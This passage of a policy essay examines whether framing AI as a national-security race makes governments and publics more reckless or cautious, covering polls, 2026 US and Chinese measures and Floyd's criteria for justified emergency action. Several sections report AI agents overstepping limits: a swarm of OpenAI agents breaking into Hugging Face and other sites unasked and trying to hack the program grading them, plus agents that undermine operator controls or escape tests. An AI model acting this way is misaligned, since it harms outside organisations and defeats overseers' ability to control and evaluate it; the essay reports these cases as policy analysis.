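The payoffs explain some of the copying without any appeal to emotion. When the maximum risk is 90%, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each in an average game, while someone who always chooses Unsafe against a safe opponent can expect about 12. But against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, playing Safe earns 5.4 points and playing Unsafe earns 6.8, so a player does slightly better by matching a reckless rival, even without becoming more tolerant of danger.

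The game could not show the effect of race language, because every pair was in a race and read the same instructions. Also, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin both sides and everyone else.

Other experiments come closer to the question's wording but measure support for autonomous weapons rather than tolerance of danger. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, surveyed 2,500 Americans to see whether external threats explain that support. Later researchers cite the paper as evidence that competition and an adversary's behaviour increase support for military AI. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.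 Both versions had an enemy, so the experiment does not show what happens when there is none.

According to *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, internet users in China became more willing to give their data to private companies when researchers reminded them of either the AI competition with the United States or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Nationalism is the probable reason. This is the clearest sign that talk of rivalry can make people relax a personal safeguard, but giving up some privacy is far less serious than accepting a catastrophe.

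In *Mikko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Mikko describes asking Americans to imagine they were president and had to decide whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. The scenario did not significantly change their views on international cooperation, but the study had only about 40 participants and could have missed any effect that was not very large.

A better experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe the same AI programme to several groups, saying that it has no rival, a commercial rival, or a rival that threatens the nation's survival. They could then measure how much risk each person accepts and ask how bad defeat would be compared with catastrophe. Those answers would show whether a description made people accept more risk by making defeat seem worse.

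### Fear of AI and support for military AI

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, found that people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to support its use by armies, the opposite of the prediction they had registered in advance. In January 2026 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

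The 9,000 respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated the risks of AI in general: job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. Support for military AI was 0.10 points higher for each extra point of perceived risk, after controlling for other views such as how beneficial people thought AI was.

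The link between perceived risk and support is small. Someone at the top of the risk scale would be only about 0.6 points more supportive than someone at the bottom, compared with 2.7 points for the same difference in perceived benefits. Willingness to use military force also predicted support better than perceived risk did. Still, the link was fairly consistent across the nine countries, and it also appeared for the fully autonomous system alone, which was the least popular use in every country.

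Jungherr and colleagues offer two main explanations. People may think their country needs AI because it is so dangerous and their adversaries will have it. This is how the race narrative would work if it succeeded. Or a high risk score may just mean that someone sees AI as important, for good and ill, and so worth using. The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot separate these explanations or show that fear caused the support.

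Alternatively, some people may choose high numbers whatever the question. That would also fit the finding that people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive of military AI, when Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to be less supportive.

When the question is about AI in general, people who see more risk tend to favour more caution. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans and found that this group was more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some systems. The two results are compatible, since people may want strict rules for AI companies and also want their own army to have whatever the enemy has. Neither survey asked how great a chance of disaster people would accept to equip their army this way.

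### Polls on safety and speed

Most recent polls come from organisations with a stake in the answer. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that Gallup's partner in its 2025 survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants America to stay ahead in technology. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, published its own poll in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 about the conflict between AI safety and keeping up with China. Pew Research Center (2026), which takes no side, surveyed American adults in June.

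| Pollster | What people considered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | How important it is that the US is the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very important, 22% not too or not at all |
| Gallup | Developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% support, 48% oppose |
| Gallup | The same, if other nations develop them first | 53% support |
| Change Research | Stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority support |
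| Future of Life Institute | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |

Support for building the weapons rose by 14 percentage points when Gallup described a rival that already had them, the largest effect of a rival in any of these polls. A rival that already has the weapons is a stronger reason to build them than a warning that a rival might. The Axios headline mentions China, but Gallup asked about other nations in general. The answers show support for investment, not necessarily tolerance of more danger, since people may have assumed that the army would test the weapons first.

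Support for leading the world in AI seems to go together with support for caution. Swartz reports that in a March 2025 survey most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, yet a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* reports that Americans who rated US dominance in AI as very important still preferred to have multinational or public-private bodies manage advanced systems. An earlier poll of 1,040 voters, reported by TIME, found 63% in favour of banning exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, a security measure that removes no safeguards.

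Voters' views on AI differ by party, but less than politicians' quarrels suggest. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for America to lead in AI. In the Change Research poll, Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead to China.

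The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute (AIPI), observes that pollsters have rarely measured views on AI rules against the rules' drawbacks. The China question does this better than most, but the drawback it presents is mild. It mentioned only the risk that America might lose its lead, not that it might lose a war or its freedom. A voter who scored that outcome at 0.9 on the earlier scale would have little reason to accept danger to avoid it. Swartz gives neither the exact question nor the size of the majority, so it is also hard to say how firm the preference was.

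Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, offer better evidence on the general choice between safety and innovation. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, and varied the features of each proposal at random. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. This preference held for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. It was among the strongest in the United States. People in China also chose safety more often, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant. The experiment did not mention a race, so it does not show whether a rival would have narrowed the gap.

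There is less evidence from China. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that 43% of the students surveyed opposed pausing "the development of large-scale AI systems for at least six months worldwide", and 35% were in favour. The question came from a March 2023 open letter. A worldwide pause would not let a rival get ahead, so the students' opposition probably has more to do with what they expect from AI than with fear of the United States.

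Leaders can also be the audience for a claim about national survival, and they may see the choice differently from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs leaned less towards safety than everyone else. These respondents were not officials, but officials tend to come from this group.

Voters can still influence what officials decide. In an experiment with British members of parliament and American and British government employees, Smetana described a realistic scenario and varied how much the public supported a nuclear strike. Public preferences could change how willing the officials were to support the strike. If the same holds for AI, public support for safety rules would restrain leaders who wanted to drop them, but only if voters knew what the leaders were deciding, which they would not if a waiver were secret.

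## When has security framing made governments more cautious about AI?

In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered an American company to cut off foreign users of its two newest models, citing national security. The administration had spent the previous year and a half promising faster AI development, so security concerns do not always lead governments to hurry.

### Protecting others by protecting oneself

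Positive linkage occurs when a state protects other countries by guarding against a danger to itself. For example, officials who fear that terrorists could use a chatbot to create a deadly virus might persuade its developer to make it refuse to help with this. Because viruses cross borders, the refusals would also protect people in other countries whom the officials never considered.

A government that protects model weights from theft to keep its lead over a rival also slows the spread of a dangerous tool. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A thief could remove the safeguards and pass on copies that nobody could recall.

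This is the strongest reply to Sears, who found that states fail to protect humanity when leaders fear a rival more than a shared danger. Positive linkage requires only that the same event would harm the leaders' own country, so they don't have to trust a rival or care about humanity.

However, security framing tends to produce too little protection. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a government that counted only American lives would ignore about 96% of the deaths in a pandemic that struck every country equally. It would reject some precautions that are well worth taking for the world as a whole.

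### The biological weapons precedent

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. His advisers' reasons were mostly about the national interest. They argued that nuclear weapons already deterred attack, that germs were unreliable on a battlefield, and that because biological weapons were cheap, American research could show weaker states how to threaten the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

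The argument about copying applies well to AI. A country that develops a model able to design viruses may end up arming others, because the model's weights are easier to steal and copy than a weapons factory.

The rest of the precedent fits AI less well. Nixon gave up a weapon that his advisers thought had little military value, and he kept a far stronger one. Officials who believe that whoever wins AI wins everything think that slowing AI would mean giving up the strongest weapon of all. The precedent is therefore a better argument for banning particular uses of AI, such as help with making viruses, than for slowing AI in general.

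The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its military laboratories and killed 68 people within six weeks. The convention had no inspections, so other countries could not prove what was happening. Nixon's decision to end the American programme had removed only the danger from American laboratories.

### Testing institutes that dropped "safety"

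Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than on bias or freedom of speech.

The United States followed in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reports that he complained that officials had imposed rules "under the guise of national security". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the new remit covered "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as well as foreign influence through adversaries' AI.

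MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission, while Carvao (2025) saw it as a shift from reducing long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness.

Dropping bias from the remit makes little difference to the chance of catastrophe. Dropping loss of control would matter more, and Lutnick's list did not mention it. But the centre returned to the subject in October 2026, when it joined the National Security Agency and the government's cyber-defence agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for AI developers. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices cover AI agents that undermine their operators' controls without being instructed to. Under the practices, developers should shut down such behaviour, confirm that they have contained the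 agent before it resumes work, and notify the government.

The centre has also continued to test for weapons risks. It worked with the company Scale AI to develop 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 advanced models on them. The models usually answered even questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

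The security label may have helped the American centre survive under an administration that disliked the word "safety". No one can test this, but a body that studies chemical weapons is easier for that administration to defend than one that studies bias.

The bigger change in the United States is that outsiders can see less of the centre's work. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The administration has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story that AmericaTeVe carries in Spanish as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The story puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year,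 about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

Both institutes probably lower catastrophic risk somewhat, because they look for the right dangers and can tell developers about flaws. But neither has the legal power to stop a release.

### Holding back American models

After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, American officials drafted an order that would let the government examine such models before release. The White House cancelled the May signing hours before executives were due at the Oval Office. The legal publication Lawfare reports that phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders derailed it, and that the loudest public objection was that the review would slow American companies in the race with China. Trump said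 he would do nothing to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

Twelve days later, the president signed Executive Order 14409. The draft would have given the government 90 days of access to a model. The final text, published in the Federal Register, gives it up to 30 days, and only if the developer agrees.

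This case is the clearest evidence that different security claims can push the same policy in opposite directions. Fear of cyberattacks led to the review, but the main public argument for shortening it was the fear of losing to China. The companies also had a commercial interest in a shorter review, so the argument about China may not have been decisive.

The government went further on 12 June, ten days after the signing, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. The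 licence requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom presumably worked on safety.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news". By then officials had cleared Mythos for a few organisations, and on 30 June they lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, as the German broadcaster DW reported.

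These decisions went against the interests of leading American companies. The intelligence firm Stratfor warned that they could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. A government that cared only about speed would not have taken that risk, so the decisions are evidence of caution.

The restrictions probably had little effect on catastrophic risk. They lasted less than three weeks, and they limited who could use a finished model but did not cover how companies build the next one. They may have given owners of vulnerable networks time to make repairs. Anthropic said officials had given it no specific details of their concern, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone fixed a problem before access resumed.

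### Chips and the American lead

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to preserve its lead. The limits change with commercial and diplomatic priorities. The government now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In November 2026 members of both parties pushed for stricter controls in the annual defence bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

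Slowing a rival could reduce danger if the leading country used the extra time for safety. In the earlier example, a government that scored defeat at 0.5 accepted a 17.5% risk when speed raised its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If chip limits raised those chances to 70% and 90%, speed would add less, and the accepted risk would fall to 11.4%.

For now, limits on chip exports are better described as a way to slow a rival than as a safety measure. The rival may respond by cutting corners or by building its own chips, as Xi has urged China to do. Export limits also make inspections harder to agree on, because each side has more to hide from the other. The limits may have slowed China, but there is little evidence that American officials have used the time to test more carefully. In June 2026 they settled for a shorter testing period than they had first planned.

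### China's checks on chatbots

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are the clearest case of a government slowing its own companies partly because it fears losing power. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules forbid content that could incite people to overthrow the state, and they require output to reflect "core socialist values".

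A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies should check this. They must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with a group of political risks. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable.

These tests delay model releases, but searching for forbidden content does little to reduce catastrophic risk directly. The rules are valuable mainly because they already give Chinese officials the power to keep a model off the market, a power American officials had to improvise in June 2026.

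Officials may now be starting to use that power against other dangers. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that the Cyberspace Administration has called for safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. The government has also sent representatives to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. But responsibility is split among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models.

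### The accord and the channel

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of their models' abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
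- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest

The accord's first layer covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and ensuring that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. These are the right subjects, and monitoring during training could catch problems that a test before release would miss. But the accord has no legal force and does not require companies to tell the government about problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single method of testing.

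The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders is weak evidence that security framing produces caution, since its text is mostly about winning the trust of customers and the public. The signers did write that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Until auditors report or Congress acts, the accord is mainly a set of written commitments.

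Four days earlier, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a direct channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI".

A direct channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack, and a quick call from Washington could stop it from retaliating. Each government would have a selfish reason to use the channel, so this is a simple example of positive linkage.

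The government can make the call only if it knows what has happened. No federal law requires American AI companies to report safety incidents, as Delo notes, so Washington might learn of the escape from Beijing.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were setting up a channel for talks on AI and expected to share methods of testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He later said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that neither government put this agreement in writing. There is no public sign that either side has used the channel.

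### Using security language to ask for oversight

Some researchers deliberately present AI as a security matter to get stricter rules. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, calls a sector "security-critical" if its worst accidents or attacks could kill thousands of people within months. He groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous germs, and argues that it should have similar rules.

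Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a company would write a "national security case", a safety case arguing that the model poses no unacceptable danger to the country. One claim might be that the model cannot help an ordinary programmer find and exploit flaws in real software. The company would need evidence for each claim.

An incident would be any event that weakens one of these claims. If a researcher found a prompt that made the model write a working attack, the company would have to report it within 24 hours, even if nobody had used the attack. A government agency could then help contain the danger, examine the model to find the cause, and order every relevant company to fix the same weakness.

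Under this definition, regulators would hear about near misses, as they do in aviation. They would also have a written claim to check, unlike the vague company promises that Khlaaf and Myers West criticised. The weakness is that companies choose their own claims and could write modest ones that few events would contradict.

Ortega's regime covers only publicly released models, though he mentions in a footnote that companies could also write such cases for models they use internally. One scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why that gap matters. A company uses a powerful new system to automate its own research. Tests show that the system is dangerous, but managers carry on because they fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them. The company loses control of the system before releasing it.

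Wasil and colleagues recommend placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. They also want regular interviews with employees, a hotline staffed by experts, emergency drills and better protection for model weights. All of these would help with both loss of control and foreign spies.

### Could the same powers serve speed?

A government that gains control over AI in the name of security may later use that control to move faster on AI, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic showed. An auditor who knows what a model can do could also tell the army how to use the model.

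The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government now decides which models companies may release, and when, without any law from Congress. The White House finished its rules for "voluntary" reviews in August 2026 but did not publish them. The article suggests that a president could secretly give his own party early access to a model, or hold back a competitor of a company his family had invested in.

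These are good reasons to design the powers carefully, but weaker reasons to refuse them. The June restrictions show that a president can find powers to control models without new legislation. If Congress did nothing, officials could still act in an emergency, but companies would have no regular duty to report.

A legal duty is also harder for a president to set aside than a discretionary power. If the law required every developer to publish a security case and report incidents within a day, a president who wanted faster AI development would have to persuade Congress to change the law or openly ignore it. If he only has the power to hold a model back, he can stop using it without telling anyone. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and asks for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule him.

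Courts may do little to check the government, because judges often defer to it on security. The appeals court did so in September when it upheld one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. Some tests also have to stay secret, because a published list of ways to make a virus would help people who want to make one. Officials could still publish who ran a test, which danger it covered and whether the model passed.

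### What separates cautious cases from reckless ones

The table compares the measures by the danger officials had in mind, what they wanted to protect, and whether outsiders can check the result.

| Measure | Danger | What they protected | Can outsiders check? | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of American biological weapons, 1969 | Spread of a cheap weapon | The United States | Partly | Lower |
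| Testing institutes | Weapons, cyberattacks | National security, the public | Less than before in the US | Somewhat lower |
| Limits on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Powerful hacking tools | National security | No | Slightly lower, briefly |
| Limits on chip exports | China's progress | The American lead | Partly | Unclear |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Forbidden content, disorder | Party rule | Hardly | Little change so far |
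| White House accord | Misbehaving models, weapons | Customers, the public | Not yet | On paper |
| US-China channel | Accidents, misunderstandings | Both countries | No | On paper |

Whether security framing makes governments more cautious seems to depend mostly on which danger officials name. They became more careful when they feared what the technology itself could do, whoever built it. When they feared a rival's lead, as Hegseth did in his January memo, they wanted to move faster or to slow the rival down. Officials often hold both fears, and the shortened review in Executive Order 14409 suggests that fear of the rival can outweigh fear of the technology even after a specific danger has alarmed them.

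The referent object, meaning what a government is trying to protect, is a better guide to what the government checks AI for than to whether it will be careful. Officials protecting a nation, a ruling party or the public have all imposed checks. The Chinese government checks for political speech because it wants to protect the Party, and the American government checks for hacking ability because it wants to protect its networks. Neither has to check for loss of control unless it sees that as a threat to what it is protecting.

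When outsiders can inspect a government's AI tests, they can see whether a promise of caution has led to any testing and whether officials have quietly stopped it. Openness does not make a government careful, as Hegseth's public memo shows.

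## When would emergency treatment of AI be justified?

On the public evidence, a government could not easily justify rushing AI development or waiving safety tests as an emergency measure. It could more easily justify a short, reviewable order to halt a dangerous system. Judging such measures requires a theory of when securitization is justified, which the Copenhagen School did not offer. The security scholar Rita Floyd built one by adapting the just war tradition, centuries of thinking about when war is permissible and how it may be fought.

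In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd counts a case as securitization only if officials take measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable, largely because of the harm those measures risk. Under her theory, officials don't need to justify a speech about an AI race, but they may need to justify waiving a safety test because of the race.

### Floyd's five criteria

The table turns each of Floyd's criteria into a question about two claims, that a rival's AI threatens the nation and that AI threatens everyone.

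| Criterion | Question for the national claim | Question for the humanity-wide claim |
|---|---|---|
| Just reason: a real threat to survival or essential character | Could a rival's AI conquer the country or remake its political order? | Could AI kill people everywhere or take control from them? |
| Just referent: what is protected meets basic human needs and respects those of outsiders | Does the government protect its people without sacrificing others? | Who decides what humanity needs? |
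| Right intention: the actor sincerely wants to protect it | Do officials fear for the nation, or want to win a domestic argument? | Do companies that ask for a slowdown fear for people, or for their market position? |
| Proportionality: the expected good exceeds the expected harm | Is preventing defeat worth the added risk of catastrophe? | Is preventing catastrophe worth the lost benefits and the concentrated power? |
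| Chance of success: better prospects than less harmful options | Would haste protect the country better than guarding its existing lead? | Would emergency powers work better than tests and treaties? |

A government may securitize an issue only if the case meets all five criteria, and even then it may choose ordinary politics instead. Floyd thinks securitization becomes a duty when ordinary politics has already failed. Her 2024 book is about when states must take emergency measures to protect people (BISA, *Author meets critics*, 2024).

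Floyd deliberately made her criteria strict and accepts that possibly no real securitization has ever met them. Her first criterion is also the hardest to apply. Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, objects that states can rarely be sure of one another's capabilities and intentions, so they cannot reliably tell a real threat from an imagined one. For example, experts disagree about whether there is an AI race.

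### The case that a Chinese lead would be dangerous

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made an unusually stark version of the national claim on 8 September 2026, when he told an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He suggested that America's large defence budget would not protect the country in that case.

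Four days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei endorsed Bessent's view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that mainly argued for slowing down, for two reasons. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

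Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

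Amodei would let democracies slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a commentary on his essay. He wrote that those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided those risks, he argued, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore supports limits on chip exports, protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

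Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that if the United States and China were neck and neck, basically nothing would prevent both from pushing on. Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead allows caution, but he wanted the United States to race to superintelligence, while Amodei wants it to use some of its existing lead to be cautious.

The weakest part of this case is the step from a lead in AI to the defeat of a country. Bauschard asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country can have the best model while its rival has better robots, more factories or stronger cyber defences. A lead of a few places on a model ranking changes little, but an ability to disable American weapons in ways the United States could not detect or repair would be a serious danger. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly examines how either country might gain or lose power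 as AGI develops.

Bauschard's point about factories can also support Amodei's argument. China makes most of the world's small drones, so a modest lead in software might help its army more than it would help the army of a country with less industry.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening anyone abroad. But China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. AI that helped China do so would be an existential threat to Taiwan's political order, and a serious but lesser threat to the United States.

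### The case that the race is largely a story

Two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing. It could discourage cooperation and careful safety work, and it could start a real race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that this is happening. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The summary of his Wire China article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that industrial constraints and Beijing's priorities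 have pushed Chinese developers to race along "other axes of progress".

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how large technology companies spread the race narrative through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against safety regulation, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also finds that it is mainly American policymakers and think tanks who believe the first country to reach AGI wins everything.

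These sources are less independent than they appear, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work. Who spread the story also matters little, since a claim can be true even if it helps the people promoting it.

The self-fulfilling part of the argument is easier to check. Two days after Amodei published his essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering". The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had asked for a slowdown and for cooperation with China, but Chinese commentators focused on his demand to keep chips from the country. A leader in Beijing who reads such essays as plans for containment has a reason to speed up AI development. Complaints in the press are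 only weak evidence that anyone in Beijing has done so.

### Chinese computing power, spending and aims

Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of computing power, so each country's supply of it is a fair test of whether China could soon take a decisive lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the American advantage at about nine to one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, one analysis expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to reach 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That comparison understates China's position, because Chinese companies also use foreign chips. Anthropic, which supports export limits, cited the analysis in a policy paper, but the same paper says America and its allies compete "from a position of great strength", a description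 that does not fit an emergency.

Spending differs too. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest about $53 billion in cloud computing and AI over three years, and later said it would add to this. A month earlier, Microsoft had said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year, more than four times Alibaba's yearly rate. These figures cover only two companies, not all spending in either country, and outsiders cannot see what the Chinese army spends.

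China's published aims are mostly to use AI widely and end its dependence on foreign chips, and they include no deadline for AGI (see the earlier section on its official texts).

The best evidence for a close race is the quality of Chinese models, which by some measures match American ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation. On the day Bessent spoke, American agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American models. If the agencies are right, copying explains how China stays close, but it would not by itself put China ahead.

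Parrack argues that the American lead in research is only a few months, while the lead in computing power is worth years. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. If China spent half of its unit on research, an American company could match that with half a unit. The United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI in its economy and army, against China's 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. The advantage would shrink if export limits failed, or if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies competed with one another. Theft could also erase the research lead overnight.

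The "missile gap" shows how a real rival can produce a false emergency. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies projected that it could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted it, but kept most of the evidence from spy planes secret. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States was well ahead, yet Kennedy greatly enlarged its missile force. The agencies had based their early estimates on what Soviet factories could build rather than what they were building. People who infer a Chinese race to superintelligence from China's talent and industry risk the same mistake. It is also possible to underestimate a rival, since the Soviet Union did catch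 up about ten years later.

On current public evidence, the national claim therefore does not meet Floyd's first criterion. China is a serious military rival, but nothing public shows that it is close to a lead that would destroy the United States or its political order. Better evidence of a specific weapon, or of a secret national project with enough chips to matter, would change that conclusion.

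### How real is the danger to everyone?

The claim that AI threatens all of humanity does not depend on China's intentions, but judging what the threat can do is similarly difficult. Floyd requires the danger to have a "sufficiently high probability" but gives no figure.

There is now evidence that AI systems can ignore the limits their developers set. Parrack lists other targets that OpenAI's agents reached in 2026, including a German software wiki, an Australian portal for Medicare statistics and an app for parks in New South Wales. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. But nobody died, and even the damage Amodei warns of falls short of extinction. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expects the possible damage to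 grow after that.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a review of the evidence from the same year, according to which it is hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

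If a 10% chance that everyone dies is high enough, the claim could meet the first criterion even though experts are uncertain. A stricter reader could say that an estimate based on surveys and argument does not establish an objective threat. The claim is at least better supported than the one about a decisive Chinese lead, because investigators have already found the agents' misbehaviour in computer records.

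### Referents, intentions and proportion

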